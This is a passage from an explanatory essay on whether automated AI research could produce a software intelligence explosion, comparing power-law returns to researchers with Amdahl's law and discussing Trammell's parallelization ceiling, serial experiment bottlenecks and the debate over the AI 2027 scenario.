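where N is the number of researchers and λ is an exponent, usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.5, twice as many produce 1.41 times as much, and 100 times as many produce 10 times as much. This is often called the "stepping on toes" effect.

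These are diminishing returns without a ceiling. The table compares an exponent of 0.5 with Amdahl's law for a serial fraction of 1%.

| Workers | Output with an exponent of 0.5 | Speedup by Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Up to about 10,000 workers, the power law predicts less output than Amdahl's law. Beyond that, Amdahl's curve is practically flat, while under the power law output still grows tenfold for every hundredfold increase in workers. Forecasts about millions of AI researchers therefore depend heavily on which formula holds for far more workers than anyone has experience with.

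### The software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

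In the simplest model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting faster and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

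This model leaves out duplicated effort, so two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. With an exponent of 0.5 on the number of researchers, two would write only 1.41 papers a month. The second doubling would then take 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and the third would take 2.25. Each doubling would take longer than the last, even though it would need the same number of papers as in the original model.

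Eth and Davidson also leave the stepping-on-toes effect out of their main chart of how progress could unfold. However, duplicated effort does less damage to their argument than the paper-writing example suggests, because they base their conclusion on historical data. To see why, let A be the level of software, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c N^λ / A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. For software to grow at a steady rate, N^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, and researchers can estimate it by comparing past software progress with the growth of the field. Human researchers duplicated each other's work too, so the estimate already includes the effect.

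After full automation on fixed chips, N grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for r, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4, partly because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. Chan and colleagues cite more recent central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels and nothing else limited progress.

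Duplicated effort still affects how quickly progress accelerates. Suppose r is 2. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, software grows four times as fast once it has improved 16-fold. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is the same, but software grows only twice as fast at that point.

A smaller exponent also reduces the initial jump in the pace of progress when AI systems replace a much smaller human workforce. Eth and Davidson speculate that this jump might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to a month or two. If the effective workforce grew 100-fold, the exponent would be 0.24 to 0.39, well below the 1 of proportional returns. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

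All of this uses values of λ and β estimated from a period when the number of researchers grew gradually, and applies them to a workforce many times larger. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill, warns that the model is probably misleading that far outside the observed range, because real research can be hard to divide and needs compute for experiments. The data are also weak. For example, counting papers misses what a laboratory learns from academic work in other fields.

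### Trammell's movable ceiling

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects to the power law itself, because it allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers take part. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

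Trammell therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology: everything that helps researchers divide a project, coordinate their work and combine the results. One of his examples is an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. If M is the number of researchers that current technology can usefully employ, then

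effective researchers = the smaller of N and M

With M at 10,000, a laboratory that increased its workforce from 10,000 to a million would gain nothing until it found better ways to work in parallel.

At any given moment this is a ceiling, like Amdahl's. Over time it can rise, because M is itself a product of research. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If M grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the ceiling has no effect and the usual models hold.
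- If M grows more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If M grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

The formula with λ and β gives a rough estimate of how fast M must grow in these cases. When the ceiling binds, M replaces N, and growth stays steady if M doubles 1/r times for every doubling of software. With r between 1.2 and 1.9, M would have to rise by 44% to 78% each time software doubled. A larger rise would accelerate progress, but a smaller one would slow it down even though r is above 1.

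Trammell doesn't estimate how fast M is growing, but he thinks that in the past it usually grew fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more. Automated researchers might also cause a large one-time jump in M, because new copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of training. But no single jump would keep up indefinitely with a workforce that kept doubling.

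### Serial experiments and coordination

Trammell attributes the ceiling to two bottlenecks. One is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the steps that must run one after another, including the gradient steps of training runs. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten each one. Running every possible experiment at once is physically impossible. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them would take a region wider than the distance light could travel in the age of the universe.

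A minimum time per experiment can stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating indefinitely. In the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's example, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the rest are shorter. If every doubling required a training run of at least a month, software would double six times in the first eight months instead of infinitely often, then continue to double once a month. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of delay, the time for one trip round the feedback loop, has been neglected. It concludes that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder than recent models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

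The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten these runs by reaching the same performance with less computation. A laboratory could also keep improving one model after its main training run instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues accept both workarounds but say it is unclear how much they can help.

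The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million different plans, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell notes that copies of one model tend to share its biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. He thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

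Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows as a problem gets harder, and a long experiment would mix the two effects. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat work would indicate the current ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much it can rise. In his underlying paper, Trammell also suggests studying whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of each other, in which case different teams could have found them at the same time, or whether each depends on earlier ones, in which case they probably had to come in order.

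Neither of the agent experiments described above answers Trammell's question. Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed as they divided it among agents, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* measured token use instead of progress.

### The dispute over "AI 2027"

Amdahl's law also came up in a debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research in stages. A "superhuman coder" makes research about five times as fast, a "superhuman AI researcher" 25 times, and a "superintelligent AI researcher" 250 times.

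*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay in response, calls the scenario the best-researched argument that very powerful AI will arrive soon, but predicts that such AI will take substantially longer. The discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* illustrates the objection. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities. AI systems become vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but barely improve the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times as fast, however good the AI systems are at the rest. If all the activities took equal time, the ten would make up 5% of the work, and research could become at most 20 times as fast.

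This is a correct use of Amdahl's formula, in which the steps that AI cannot speed up replace the steps that processors cannot share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same idea to people who work with AI assistants, using the share of a task that is new as the serial fraction. If AI does all the routine work instantly but a person still has to think through the 10% that is new, the task can go at most ten times as fast.

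The objection assumes that the slow activities stay slow. One reply is that AI researchers can be faster as well as more numerous. A laboratory with enough chips for 900 copies at human speed might instead run 30 copies at 30 times human speed. Even if the ten activities gained nothing from extra workers, each would take a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. This works for thinking and writing code. However, adding chips speeds up a single chain of thought only to a point, so reaching 30 times human speed may require faster models or faster chips, not just more chips.

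Researchers can also avoid slow steps. The person who gave the example of 200 activities conceded that someone who chooses experiments very well can make up for the time each one takes. Amdahl's formula assumes that a project always contains the same amount of every activity, but a researcher might replace a long experiment with several short ones. Eth and Davidson also note that when AI does 95% of the tasks, human researchers can move to the other 5% and put 20 times as much effort into them. With an exponent of 0.5 for duplicated effort, though, that would speed up those tasks only about 4.5-fold.

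Part of the disagreement was about definitions. One participant read each milestone in *AI 2027* as defined by the weakest ability that holds research back. A "superhuman AI researcher" would then not have the ten weak activities that the objection assumes, and the objection becomes a reason to expect the milestone later. The follow-up essay, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, admits having misunderstood the term. It still finds the largest speedups hard to believe, but allows that this could be a failure of intuition. A defender of the scenario, replying under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, said that the scenario's analysis already accounted for the bottlenecks, but stressed that the estimates were very uncertain.

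In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones offers a way to measure AI's effect on a field. In his model, the effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Companies have begun to publish figures for that share. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law. The actual speedup could be smaller, because the 26% may include work that nobody would have done without AI, or larger, because AI also helps with much of the other 74%.

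Experiments remain the hardest bottleneck to avoid, because they use the same chips as the AI researchers and take time however fast those researchers think. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, but small experiments already predict some large-scale results, as scaling laws do for loss, and better methods might let them predict more.

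Human researchers face the same bottleneck, and today's pace of progress already reflects the time they spend waiting. Chan and colleagues argue that a large workforce must matter, because progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. It probably would, but a tenfold increase in their number or speed would not accelerate progress by as much. For example, if a project spends half its time on researchers' work and half on experiments, making the researchers ten times slower would make it take 5.5 times as long, while making them ten times faster would finish it only 1.8 times as fast.
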